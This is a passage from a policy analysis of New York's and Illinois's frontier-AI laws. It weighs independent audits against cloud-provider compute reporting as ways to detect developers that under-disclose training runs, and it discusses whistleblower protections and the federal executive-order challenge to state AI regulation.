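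If this was the developer's only large model, the developer could claim that the act did not apply to it and hire no auditor. A computing provider with its own duty to report would still have reported the chip-hours to the state.

| What the developer does | Auditor with the developer's records | Provider that reports independently |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have run safety tests that it skipped | Likely to catch it, from test records | Would not catch it |
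| Leaves one large model out of its disclosures | Could catch it, from training logs or invoices | Could catch it, if the total was well above the threshold |
| Denies having any model above the threshold | Would not catch it, because there is no audit | Could catch it, if the total was well above the threshold |
| Claims 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 | Could catch it, from training logs | Unlikely to catch it from invoices alone |
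| Splits a training run between several providers | Could catch it, from all the providers' invoices | Would see only its own part |

An auditor can also ask for the internal records of a company such as Google, which has no outside provider to report on it. When the provider and developer are separate companies, the provider's report is harder for the developer to manipulate and could arrive much earlier than an audit. The federal cloud proposal gave providers 15 days to report, whereas an annual audit may start months after training has finished.

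Cooley is therefore right that Illinois has moved beyond self-reporting, but this is mainly true of safety practices. The audit could show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which no cloud provider could show. The audit is a much weaker way to find out who has trained a frontier model.

Whistleblowers are another possible source of information under the Illinois act. Its main whistleblower section, like SB 53, protects employees who deal with critical safety incidents. But the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar any employer from punishing an employee who discloses "any violation" of the new law in good faith. That should protect an engineer who schedules a developer's training runs. It might also protect a cloud company employee who reports a customer, because the wording does not require the violation to be by the employee's own employer. This still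 falls far short of a reporting system, because it depends on one person noticing a problem and deciding to report it.

### No duty on cloud companies as providers

Both acts define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model or starts to train one. Renting chips to a developer or hosting its finished model does not make a company a frontier developer. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models has duties for those models, but not for its customers' models.

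One clause in each act is worded more loosely. It sets the $1,000 daily penalty for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. The clause almost certainly doesn't cover a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model, because the penalty applies only when the section requires a statement, and only large frontier developers must file one.

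DIGIT can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" by regulation. It could plausibly use this power to require developers to disclose their training compute. Requiring cloud companies to report on their customers would be riskier, because the rest of the RAISE Act gives them no duty that such a rule could implement. California's vetoed SB 1047 proposed that cluster operators keep customer records, but New York and Illinois took SB 53 as their model instead.

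### The federal challenge to state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. According to Mondaq, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump wanted to avoid "50 discordant" state standards.

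Trump's order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and asked Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

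None of this cancels a state law. The federal government would need a court to strike the law down, or an act of Congress (or a valid regulation under one) that overrides it, which is called preemption.

The order told Commerce to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. xAI made a similar argument in December 2025 when it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A developer could also use this argument against a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The argument would be weaker against a requirement that cloud companies send a regulator confidential records of chip-hours, because that looks much more like an ordinary business filing.

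The government could also argue that one state's rules burden commerce in all the others. New York and Illinois can answer that they regulate only models with some connection to their own state. The Supreme Court made this kind of challenge harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

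No federal suit against the RAISE Act or the Illinois act is known as of late November 2026. National Law Review's guide, written after the attorney general's announcement on 17 November, tells developers to register by 1 January and mentions no court order delaying that deadline.

Congress could override the New York and Illinois acts, but it has found preemption difficult to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. There is no sign that Congress had overridden either act by late November 2026.

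A federal bill could also affect whether states can require cloud reporting. Trump's order said the draft bill should not override state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". This exception was probably meant for local decisions about land and power, but a state might argue that it also protects a law on cluster operators' records. If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier AI at all, a state could lose both its existing disclosure rules and the chance to add a cloud reporting duty.

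A federal law could replace some state reports even if it didn't preempt state law. New York may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, as California does, but they would have to send the state copies of their reports. Illinois lets developers follow a qualifying federal standard instead of its whole act, but that standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that covered only incident reports, like the one Representative Moran proposed, might qualify in New York but would not qualify in Illinois.
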